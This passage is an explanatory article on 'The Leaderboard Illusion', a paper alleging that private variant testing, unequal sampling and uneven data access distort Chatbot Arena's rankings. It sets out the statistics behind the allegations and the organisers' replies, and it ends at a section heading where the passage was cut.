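# "The Leaderboard Illusion" and its allegations against Chatbot Arena's rankings

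## How Chatbot Arena ranks models and how the paper audited it

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by visitors' votes. On 29 April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, posted *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site. They allege that a handful of companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score; Meta tested the most, at 27. They also allege that the Arena put closed commercial models into more battles than open ones and removed fewer closed models, which gave a few companies far more user data than anyone else. Training on that data improves a model's results on Arena-style questions, so they argue that the rankings partly measure how well a company has adapted to the Arena.

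The charge mattered because many people relied on the ranking. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in spring 2023. The organisers' methods paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. In spring 2025, LMArena's post *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) put the total at more than three million votes on over 400 public models. Hemmadi, in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* (2025), reported that the volunteer project had become a for-profit company in April 2025, and that models from the Chinese startup DeepSeek had been climbing the leaderboard days before they set off a stock market scare that January. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that billions of dollars of investment now depended on the scores.

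Some people doubted the rankings before the paper came out. Willison had wondered why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked 20th. A few weeks before publication, people also learned that the version of Meta's Llama 4 near the top of the leaderboard was not the version Meta had released. LMArena had openly advertised more than 300 pre-release tests as a perk for its users, but outsiders were surprised by how many a single company could run and that the losing scores stayed hidden.

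### From a vote to a rank

In each battle, a visitor types a prompt and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of them, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers filter out conversations in which a name such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" appears, since a voter who knows the model may vote for the brand. The platform alone picks the two models, and it changes the odds of each being picked as models come and go, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

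Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme, while most can say which of two answers they prefer. The price is that the votes need converting into a ranking. A plain win rate will not do, since a model that has mostly met weak opponents will look strong. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a single strength, βi, and assumes that

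P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. When one model is stronger, its chance of winning rises towards certainty as the gap in strength grows. Only the gap affects these chances, so the organisers can fix one model's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In the published method, votes on rarer pairings also count for more, which stops the pairs that the site shows most often from dominating the result.

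Strengths on this scale are small decimals, so the Arena converts them into something that looks like a chess rating:

Arena score = 1000 + (400/ln 10)β.

Suppose one model leads another by 50 points. Dividing by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7, gives a gap in β of 0.288, and the first formula turns that into a win rate of about 57%. A lead of 100 points means 64%. At 400 points the odds reach ten to one, or 91%. A ten-point lead, by contrast, means winning about 51.4% of the time, which no single user would notice. (Many people still call these points "Elo", after the chess system that the site used at first.)

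Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and comes with a confidence interval. The paper approximates the standard error of a model's score after n votes as 347/√n points, assuming its opponents are about as strong as it is. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 12 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

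The intervals also determine the ranks. In Chiang and colleagues' scheme, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If the top two models score 1310 and 1295, each with an interval of 12 points either way, the lower end of the first (1298) falls below the upper end of the second (1307), so both rank first. The rule is designed to make it unlikely that any model ranks lower than it deserves, although some will rank higher than they deserve.

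### What the method takes for granted

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which votes came in, but not for errors in the set-up. "The Leaderboard Illusion" focuses its statistical criticism on the set-up, arguing that the Arena's practices violate three assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model.

One assumption is unbiased sampling, meaning that each score should come from a representative set of results. If a company tests ten variants and publishes only the highest score, that score is probably high partly by luck, just as a student's best result from ten exam sittings overstates their ability. Even if the voting is fair and the formula is applied correctly to each variant, choosing which score to publish introduces a bias that the published confidence interval doesn't account for.

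The method also needs conditions to stay constant. It compares models that have never met through their shared opponents, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C. In the paper's example, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. We can infer that Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but not whether he would win at tennis. On the Arena, visitors write the questions, and the mix of languages and subjects changes over time. After a model leaves the site, its results on old questions still affect the scores of the models it faced.

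Finally, the battles must connect all the models. If the models fall into two groups that have never battled each other, the votes can't show how the groups compare, because adding 100 points to every model in one group would fit the data equally well. A few battles between the groups may not be enough. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that if one group wins every battle against the other, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. For every possible division of the models into two groups, each group therefore needs at least one win over the other.

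The organisers never assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula described voters exactly. Chiang and colleagues compute their intervals with a "sandwich" estimator, a standard correction that keeps intervals valid in large samples even when the formula is only approximately right. This is a fair answer to the objection that human taste does not follow a logistic curve, but it does not correct a score picked for being the highest. It also does not fix comparisons with retired models, because their guarantee for the table of win rates requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of being drawn, and pairs that include a retired model are no longer drawn.

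### Who wrote it

By Hemmadi's count, eight of the 13 authors were from Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, or Cohere Labs, its non-profit research arm. The others came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and Waterloo, and from the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, where its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th when the paper appeared. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the ranking did not show whether a model suited the business customers the company wants.

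The authors disclose this interest and say their own experience on the site led them to the study. In a passage Willison reproduces, they say Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to get fewer battles than closed models. They complained to the organisers in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that followed that some companies were testing several variants in private. The next month the organisers published a policy that, in the authors' account, committed them to a consistent sampling rate. The authors thought the disparities continued and began collecting data.

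The authors say that Cohere submitted private variants for the first time in early 2025, to measure what a company gains from private testing. They list six codenames, four on the main leaderboard and two on the leaderboard for models that read images. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, counts nine unreleased Cohere models tested since January 2025, two to three times as many as it tested for OpenAI or xAI. Some of the difference between the two Cohere counts may be due to timing, since the authors' search ended in March and Arena's count continued after that. A smaller company could therefore get private tests once it knew to ask. The two sides dispute whether every company knew, and Arena points out that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

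Cohere stood to gain from the reforms the paper recommends. That doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at what the authors chose to count and how they grouped it. Much of the evidence comes from public leaderboard files, so anyone can redo those counts. Chatbot Arena's organisers also had a stake, because they had just turned the site into a business.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" has changed since April 2025. Hemmadi notes that Cohere Labs corrected its figures for Google's private tests soon after publication, and the revised preprint includes the confidence intervals that Arena had complained were missing. The paper also appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that UBC Computer Science (2025) lists as running from 30 November to 7 December in Mexico City and San Diego. The conference abstract is more guarded than the preprint's. It replaces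 Meta's name with "one provider", and the largest claimed gain from training on Arena data, 112%, now refers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 hard prompts judged by an AI model. The preprint's abstract had put the gain "on the arena distribution", which a reader could take to mean the live site.

### The evidence

The paper draws on about two million battles and on records of 243 public models from 42 providers. These data come from several collections that differ considerably in which conclusions they can support.

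| Collection | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle records from the Arena, public or shared with Cohere | About 1.8 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | How the languages of prompts changed |
| Snapshots of the public leaderboard | 14,300 entries on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | Battle counts, removals, each provider's share of the data |
| Cohere's logs of prompts sent to its models | 197,217 single-turn conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | How often prompts repeat |
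| Scrape of the main site | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | Private variants, sampling rates |
| Scrape of the image leaderboard | About 500 battles | March 2025 | Private variants that read images |

The battle records look like the strongest of these sources, though most lack prompts and list only the two models, the winner and tags for language and subject. The public records stop in August 2024. After that, the series relies on battles involving Cohere's own models, a fifth of which the Arena shares with the company on request. This should barely distort the language trends, since visitors write their first prompt before any model has answered.

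The paper's claim of secret testing depends on data scraped from the Arena. The researchers wrote a script that opened the Arena in a browser about 150 times a day and asked both models, "Who are you?" The question was meant to reveal each model's maker and to keep the script's votes out of the rankings, because the Arena discards votes where a model has identified itself. The script then asked something too easy to separate the models, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. When a model with a codename that appeared on no public list repeatedly answered that Meta had trained it, the researchers attributed it to Meta.

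Asking the models who made them identified 64 private models from ten providers and left 14 codenames without an owner. "The Leaderboard Illusion" acknowledges that this method is approximate. Chatbots can be wrong about who made them, and several of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they came from OpenAI or Google. The paper reassigned those models based on their codenames. Some attributions rest on dozens of matching answers and a few on only one, but Arena's reply, which disputes six of the paper's claims, does not dispute these attributions. The sampling rates are rougher. With 150 battles a day, a model whose true rate is 10% could easily appear in anywhere from 5% to 15% of them.

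The scrape also covers only the three months leading up to Llama 4, so Meta was at its busiest. Companies with no launch due that spring may have tested far more at other times than the count shows.

The authors did not have the Arena's raw votes. The organisers remove duplicates and suspicious voting before releasing data, so the authors could not investigate vote-rigging and did not try to. The organisers also remove private battles, and none of the datasets in the table includes scores for other companies' private variants. The authors could count Meta's variants, but they could not see how much the scores differed or how much Meta gained by choosing among them. To study this, they relied on simulation and a small experiment with Cohere's own models.

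## Private testing and publishing only the best score

### Counting the variants

Between January and March 2025, the authors' script asked codenamed models on the main leaderboard who had made them. Twenty-seven answered Meta, ten answered Google and seven answered Amazon. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also lists four models for Cohere, two each for OpenAI and Nvidia, and one each for xAI, Alibaba, StepFun and Reka. Another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images bring Meta's total to 43. The authors found none from academic labs. Any of these counts may be too low, because 14 codenames were not matched to a developer.

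Meta's count could also be too high. The researchers recorded 73 matching answers from a model called kronus and at least eight from each of 19 others, but only 18 in total from the remaining seven, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, with no more than four from any one of them. Meta also publishes Llama's weights, so any company can fine-tune a copy, which may still call itself Llama. Nvidia's two test models called themselves Llama Nemotron, "built on Llama from Meta", but they also mentioned Nvidia, so the researchers could attribute them correctly. If a company had not trained its copy to give the company's name, the researchers would have counted that copy as Meta's.

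Dropping all seven unicorn-engine models leaves Meta with 20, still twice Google's number. Six of the 16 image models rest on four or fewer answers, and excluding both groups would reduce the total from 43 to 30. Sara Hooker, the paper's senior author at Cohere, said the organisers did not dispute the preliminary findings when her team shared them, according to TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark*.

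A company's private variants may not all have been candidates for the same release. A Google DeepMind engineer told TechCrunch that the team behind Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had sent only one of Google's ten variants. The scraped answers fit this, since one model's answers named Gemma and the other nine models' answers mentioned only that Google had trained them. If those nine were split evenly among three products, Google was choosing the best of three for each, which raises the published score much less than choosing the best of nine. Meta's 27 variants may likewise have included candidates for more than one Llama 4 model.

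"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that the practice began before the period its data covers. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. The paper argues that a company could hardly top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but Google may already have had an update ready.

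### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, over a weekend in early April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that a version of Maverick quickly reached second place on the Arena. That version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was tuned for conversation, and Meta never released it.

The organisers responded by publishing more than 2,000 battle results and adding the downloadable Maverick to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, they wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a user's 11 April post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in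 benchmark rankings*.

Meta answered that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

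In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him, and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve its scores. He was leaving to start his own company and criticized much else at Meta, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes, but his account agrees with what outsiders had already found.

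None of this shows how Meta chose the experimental Maverick, or whether it was one of the 27. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* links the two, describing a provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". However, only the model's leaderboard entry was public. The episode does show that two versions of one model can fare very differently with Arena voters, which matters for judging how much a company can gain by testing many.

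### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits N identical copies of a model. Each copy's score is its true strength plus an error that depends on which votes came in. One evenly matched battle provides 1/4 of a unit of Fisher information, the standard measure of how much a result helps us estimate an unknown quantity. After n such battles, the standard error of the Bradley-Terry strength is 1/√(n/4), or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 to convert to Arena points gives the 347/√n used earlier, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes.

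Now let F(x) be the chance that one copy scores below x. The best of N copies scores below x only if all of them do, and the chance of that is F(x)^N. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the best score is less likely than a single score to fall below any given level. Adding up the difference over all levels gives the average excess:

E[best score] − E[single score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx.

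This is positive whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the excess with the formula σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N is the number of copies. This gives 17.7 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each. But the formula is an approximation for very large N and is too high at 50. The exact average for the highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is 2.25σ, or about 14 points. Arena reports about 11 from its own simulation. The exact figure would be just under 13 for Meta's 27 variants and less than 4 for two copies. So when the copies are identical, the two sides' estimates differ by only a few points, and the effect is small, since a 14-point lead means winning 52% of battles.

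The organisers add that this error fades as new votes come in, and they are right. Suppose a company picks a copy after 3,000 votes, and the copy then collects 9,000 more. The lucky votes now make up a quarter of the total, and the excess falls from 14 points to about 3.5. However, Arena also says that it used to announce a pre-tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. A launch score could therefore rest entirely on the votes that the company had used to choose the model. At 2,000 votes the expected excess for 50 copies is about 17 points, and launch is when a ranking gets the most attention. (Arena has since promised to mark some such scores as provisional.)

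### When the variants really differ

No company would test 50 identical copies in earnest. Real variants differ in their training data, settings or random starting points, and some are better than others. The authors' model allows for this by giving each variant a true strength of its own:

measured score = family average + real difference + voting noise.

If the real differences between variants have a standard deviation of σ_true and the noise has one of σ_noise, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ_noise²). The highest of 50 scores will, on average, exceed the family average by 2.25 of these standard deviations, or about 47 points if σ_true = 20 and each variant gets 3,000 votes. "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives 56, which its rougher formula produces when the noise is left out. With the noise included, that formula gives nearly 59.

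The model in "The Leaderboard Illusion" can be used to divide the lift into strength and luck, though the paper does not do this. When a variant scores well above its siblings, the share of its lead that is real is on average σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_noise²). With a spread of 20 points, that is 400/440, or 91%, so about 43 of the 47 points are real strength with Arena voters and about 4 are luck. The next table repeats this calculation for narrower spreads, each with 50 variants and 3,000 votes per variant.

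| Real spread among variants (standard deviation) | Expected lift of the winner | Real strength | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

As the variants differ more in actual strength, the total gain rises but the part due to luck shrinks, because those differences increasingly decide which variant scores highest. For 27 variants, every lift in the table would be about a ninth smaller.

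"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes the entire score increase from publishing only the best variant as bias. Arena's organisers consider most of it progress, writing that "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing." The organisers have the better statistical case. If the chosen variant really does win more battles, new voters will confirm its score, and there is no error to correct. The proof in the previous section applies only to the last column of the table.

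The comparison between companies may still be unfair. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also simulates a case in which model family A is weaker on average than family B, but A's maker tests several variants privately while B's maker submits only one, and A ranks higher. B's maker may well have had a stronger variant without knowing that Arena voters would prefer it. The paper notes that companies usually end development with several candidates, each better at different tasks, so choosing which one to submit is a real decision. The ranking can therefore order the released models correctly and still mislead readers about which company builds better models.

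The 43 points also measure only how well a model does with Arena voters. Willison observes that these voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. Variants that differ mainly in such habits could score 20 points apart on the Arena yet be equally useful to someone writing software. Private testing would then improve a company's rank with little benefit to its customers.

### The corrected simulation

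Much of the public argument was about a chart in the first version of the paper, on which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The chart came from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs for each number of variants from one to 50. For the best of ten to stand 100 points above average, the variants need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That typically puts the best about 200 points above the worst, enough to beat it in three battles out of four. This contradicts The Decoder's report that a company could gain those 100 points even with minimal differences between versions.

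The organisers objected to the simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They pointed out that it did not use the Bradley-Terry model and that the choice of variance determined the result. The objection about variance is the serious one, since nothing in the Arena's data supported so wide a spread. The objection about the model matters less, because Bradley-Terry scores based on thousands of votes follow a bell curve closely anyway. The organisers also complained that the chart mixed real differences between models with voting noise, but it contained no voting noise. The simulation drew true strengths and picked the highest, so the entire lift on the chart was real strength, and the chart did not illustrate the bias the paper had proved.

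The organisers then made a mismatched comparison of their own. They simulated 50 identical submissions, found a negligible effect and called it "an order of magnitude less than claimed", but the paper's figure was for variants that differ. Judging by The Decoder's summary, the organisers had wrongly objected in their first public statement that the paper's simulation assumed equally strong variants.

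An appendix to the second version of the preprint revises the figures, putting the lift at 50 points for 20 differing variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. It treats identical variants separately and describes differing variants as the more realistic case. However, a summary box in the same version still gives a lift of about 100 points for ten variants. The new spread is more believable than the old one, but it is also an assumption. Only the companies and the organisers have the scores that would show how far apart real variants are.

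### The test with Cohere's own models

To get real scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that reads images, in March 2025. They did not tell the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. The researchers submitted only two copies to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time.

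Arena objected that "The Leaderboard Illusion" left out confidence intervals that the organisers had shared. Arena gives the scores as 1069 (±27) and 1054 (+18/−22), so the intervals overlap heavily. With errors that large, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart in about a third of tests. Under Arena's ranking rule, the two copies might well have held nearly the same rank.

Identical models should have overlapping intervals, though, and the overlap does not answer the paper's point that a company allowed to choose could publish 1069 and withhold the other score. The objection does show that the gain was small relative to the uncertainty. By the paper's own formula, intervals this wide correspond to between 600 and 1,200 votes per copy, and more votes would have narrowed the gap.

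Singh, Nan and colleagues also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the errors were about as large as for the smaller model, chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only about once in 40 tests, so voters probably did prefer one variant. This is the paper's best evidence that a company can learn something from private testing that it cannot learn from its own tests, but a single pair is too little to estimate a typical spread. The researchers nevertheless featured the experiment prominently in their NeurIPS slides, as part of their first finding.

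### Who could test, and what they had to publish

"The Leaderboard Illusion" accuses the organisers of an "unstated policy" of letting a few preferred companies test many variants. Hooker told TechCrunch that "only a handful" of companies had learned that private testing was available. Arena points to its published policy of March 2024 and replies that any company may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity. It says large labs submit more because they develop more models.

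Both accounts are partly right. A written policy existed, and Cohere got its tests. "The Leaderboard Illusion" presents no case of a company that asked and was refused. It infers favouritism from the uneven counts and the absence of academic labs, but a university group with one model to release has little reason to test ten. But Arena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this plain. The Decoder reported that the organisers also wrote on X that they try to meet all requests "within our capacity", which leaves them to decide who gets how much when capacity runs short. Those decisions affect more than scores, since every extra variant also brings its maker more user data.

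The organisers first responded to the criticism about hidden scores by saying that their policy stops companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because the Arena publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer. A company can follow the policy and still publish only its highest score by releasing whichever model scored best. The policy should at least prevent a company from taking credit for one model's score while releasing another, but Meta had done that with Maverick three weeks earlier.

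The organisers later defended choosing the best variant as useful, but they would not publish the losing scores. TechCrunch quotes them as saying it "makes no sense" to show scores for models that the public cannot try. This objection has some merit, since nobody outside the company could check what such a score referred to. But Willison wanted only a footnote, not a full leaderboard of unreleased models. If a company ran 21 models over two months before choosing a winner, the footnote would give that number and the scores of the other 20. A reader could then estimate the spread among the variants and how much of the winner's lead was luck.

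## Unequal sampling, user data and the gains from training on it

Each battle sends a real user's question to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep the question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that more battles give a company more questions to train on and that this training raises its scores, though the evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first.

### How often each model appears

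The authors took sampling rates from the battles that their script recorded in early 2025. For each company they report the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day with at least 100 battles. Some of the results:

| Company | Model | Status | Battles that day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma | private variant | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | released | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
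| xAI | anonymous-test | private variant | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia | private variant | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | released | 24 of 182 | 13.2% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | released | 23 of 182 | 12.6% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear | private variant | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | released | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain | private variant | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

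Samples this small leave wide margins of error. Google's true rate that day could have been from about 27% to 42%, OpenAI's from 25% to 44%, and Reka's from 1% to 8%. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is therefore real, but the order in the middle is unreliable.

Reporting each company's highest daily sampling rate also favours companies with many models, just as publishing the best of many scores does. The daily counts cover 18 Google models and only one from Reka. If every model had a true rate of 10%, the highest of 18 measured rates on a single day would still average between 14% and 15%. A company with more models also has more launches, and the Arena shows models most often when they are new. Only four of Google's 18 models rose above 11%, and all four were private variants. On 31 January two of them, enigma and goblin, took 88 of the 304 places in the sampled battles.

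Google's released models peaked at 10.6%, below DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, whose weights anyone can download. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model then about a year old, never rose above 1.7%. These figures suggest that the Arena favours new and strong models more than closed ones.

LMArena gave the same explanation in its April 2025 post, writing that users want frequent access to the best models and early access to new ones, so the site shows both more often. Arena adds that it does this "regardless of provider". *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the rates "often entirely inconsistent with the stated policy", yet it says in an appendix that this policy gives extra weight to new models and the top ten.

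Some cases don't fit this pattern, though. Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B was new in March 2025, yet it appeared in only 5 of the script's 151 battles on its best day. If its true rate had been 10%, a count that low would be expected on fewer than one day in 500. Reka's variant was also new. The organisers may have had practical reasons, such as slow or limited access to those models, but they have not explained these cases.

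### The rule the organisers had published

In their 2024 methods paper, Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing battles by how much the site would learn from them. The chance of drawing a pair of models is proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of battles the pair has already had and σ² is the estimated variance of its results. The first term is the standard error of the pair's win rate now, and the second is the standard error after one more battle. The difference is what that battle would add in precision.

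If two pairs have equal variance, with σ set to 1, one more battle reduces the standard error for a pair with 100 battles from 0.1 to 0.0995, a drop of about 0.0005. For a pair with 1,000 battles, the drop is about 0.000016. The less-tested pair therefore gets about 31 times the weight.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* finds no sign that the site used this rule and recommends that the organisers adopt it. The rule would stop the site from favouring leading models merely because users enjoy them, but it would not spread data evenly among companies. A new variant has no battles yet, so under the rule the site would show it often, and a company that submitted ten variants would still collect far more questions than a company that submitted one.

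The rule would also improve the ranking's precision only slightly. Chiang and colleagues tested it in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the models' scores, which determine the ranking.

Unequal sampling does not by itself raise or lower scores, because the scoring method reweights the votes to correct for it. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, states that scores remain unbiased whatever the sampling odds. A rarely shown model mainly collects votes more slowly. A model in 3.3% of battles needs ten times as long to collect 3,000 votes as one in 34%, and its maker receives a tenth as many questions per day.

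### Who receives the questions

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google received 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7% and the 41 open-source models 8.9%, which leaves 61.4% for closed models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

The totals partly reflect how many models each group had. About 120 of the 243 public models were closed. The average closed model received roughly 0.51% of the data, which is 1.4 times as much as the average open-weight model (0.36%) and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one (0.22%). Meta's Llama models count as open-weight, so the imbalance between large and small organisations is much greater than that between closed and open models.

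Nobody outside the companies measured these flows of data. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates them by applying each company's share of the battle counts on the public leaderboard to about three million votes. Each vote involves two models, which makes six million answers, and OpenAI's 20.4% share comes to about 1.2 million. Both models in a battle receive the same question, so OpenAI could see up to 40.8% of the questions. The true figure is lower because its models sometimes face each other.

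The estimates also leave out private battles, so they probably understate how much data companies that tested many variants received. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

How much of this data a developer can collect depends on who hosts the model. If the Arena reaches the model through the developer's own API (the interface other software uses to send it requests), the developer receives every question. If another firm hosts the model, the developer must rely on public data releases or ask the organisers for up to 20% of the model's conversations.

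Cohere's API logged 567,319 requests from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, while the organisers gave Cohere records of 43,729 battles from the year to March 2025. The smaller set has the advantage of including users' votes. An API request contains the user's question but not the vote, which comes after the model has answered. Cohere's API also served its open-weight Aya models, so a developer of open models can have full access to the requests too.

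Public releases narrow the gap, though with a delay. LMArena said in its anniversary post that it had released 1.5 million prompts for research, and it later published another 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025).

### Is the open share 9% or 41%?

The first version of the paper put open-source models at 8.8% of the data. Arena called this a serious undercount, pointing out that it left out Llama and Gemma, and gave the share of open models as 40.9%.

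The two sides were mostly counting different things. The paper uses "open-source" only for models with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, and classes Llama, Gemma and other models with restrictive licences as open-weight. The paper's two groups total 38.6%, which is 2.3 points below the organisers' figure. Differences in dates or in how licences were sorted could easily account for the remaining gap.

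LMArena described its figure as the share of battles "involving an open model", but it was probably counting places in battles, as "The Leaderboard Illusion" did. If open models filled 38.6% of the places and the site paired models at random, about 62% of battles would include at least one. Either way, closed models received about three-fifths of the data, so LMArena's objection corrects a misleading number but does not refute the paper's main claim about data.

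### How often questions repeat

Data from past battles would help a company most if users repeated their prompts. "The Leaderboard Illusion" measured repetition in Cohere's logs of single-turn conversations. Removing duplicates within each month shrank the collection by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Counting near-copies raised the figure to 9%.

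Arena's organisers had studied the same question, but emphasised new prompts rather than repeated ones. Their *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and reports that about 75% of each day's prompts differed clearly from any prompt on an earlier day. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because they measure similarity differently and the organisers' study compares each prompt with all earlier days, while *The Leaderboard Illusion* compares pairs of months. The findings are compatible, however, since both studies find that most prompts are new and a substantial minority are not.

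Many of the repeats are of little use to a company. Variations on "hi" make up 2.1% of the organisers' data, and the organisers remove the excess copies before calculating scores. Other duplicates come from one user putting the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. Some are favourite puzzles, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which users try on each new release. LMSYS, the group that first ran the Arena, found in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) that about 9% of prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates and that removing them barely changed its win rate.

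About 70% of each month's prompts are new, but LMArena went too far when it concluded from this that no model could predict what it would be asked. A model can benefit from training on thousands of similar questions and the kinds of answers voters like, even if the exact questions never recur. "The Leaderboard Illusion" tested this benefit directly.

### The training experiment

The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family, changing only the mix of training examples. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. They trained each copy for about 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, or roughly 166,000 examples per copy.

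The researchers then gave the copies the 500 prompts of ArenaHard. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The table below also shows each win rate as a gap on the Arena's points scale.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Gap to Llama-3.1-8B, in points | MMLU |
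|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The 112% in the abstract is the relative increase in the win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It does not mean that the Arena score doubled. The percentage also depends heavily on the starting point, and a model that already won 60% of its comparisons could not improve by 112%. The gain is still large, and chance could not plausibly explain it in a test of 500 prompts.

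Arena objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment does not show any gain on the Arena itself. The authors chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. The organisers published the test themselves, so it is awkward for them to dismiss it as unrepresentative.

Even so, they are right that the correlation does not settle the matter. It shows that models which do well with voters also tend to do well on ArenaHard, but not that a model trained to do better on ArenaHard will gain as much with voters. Training could teach a model a style that GPT-4o scores higher than people do. The authors could have tested this by entering all three copies on the Arena, where they were already running private variants of other models. The experiment makes a gain with voters likely but gives no reliable estimate of its size.

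The comparison also has no control for ordinary chat data. The added Arena examples replaced examples from Cohere's collection, so a model trained on real conversations from another website might have improved as well. If the Arena examples included answers written by stronger models, the small model could also have gained by imitating them, without learning anything specific to the Arena's questions.

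### Overfitting or improvement?

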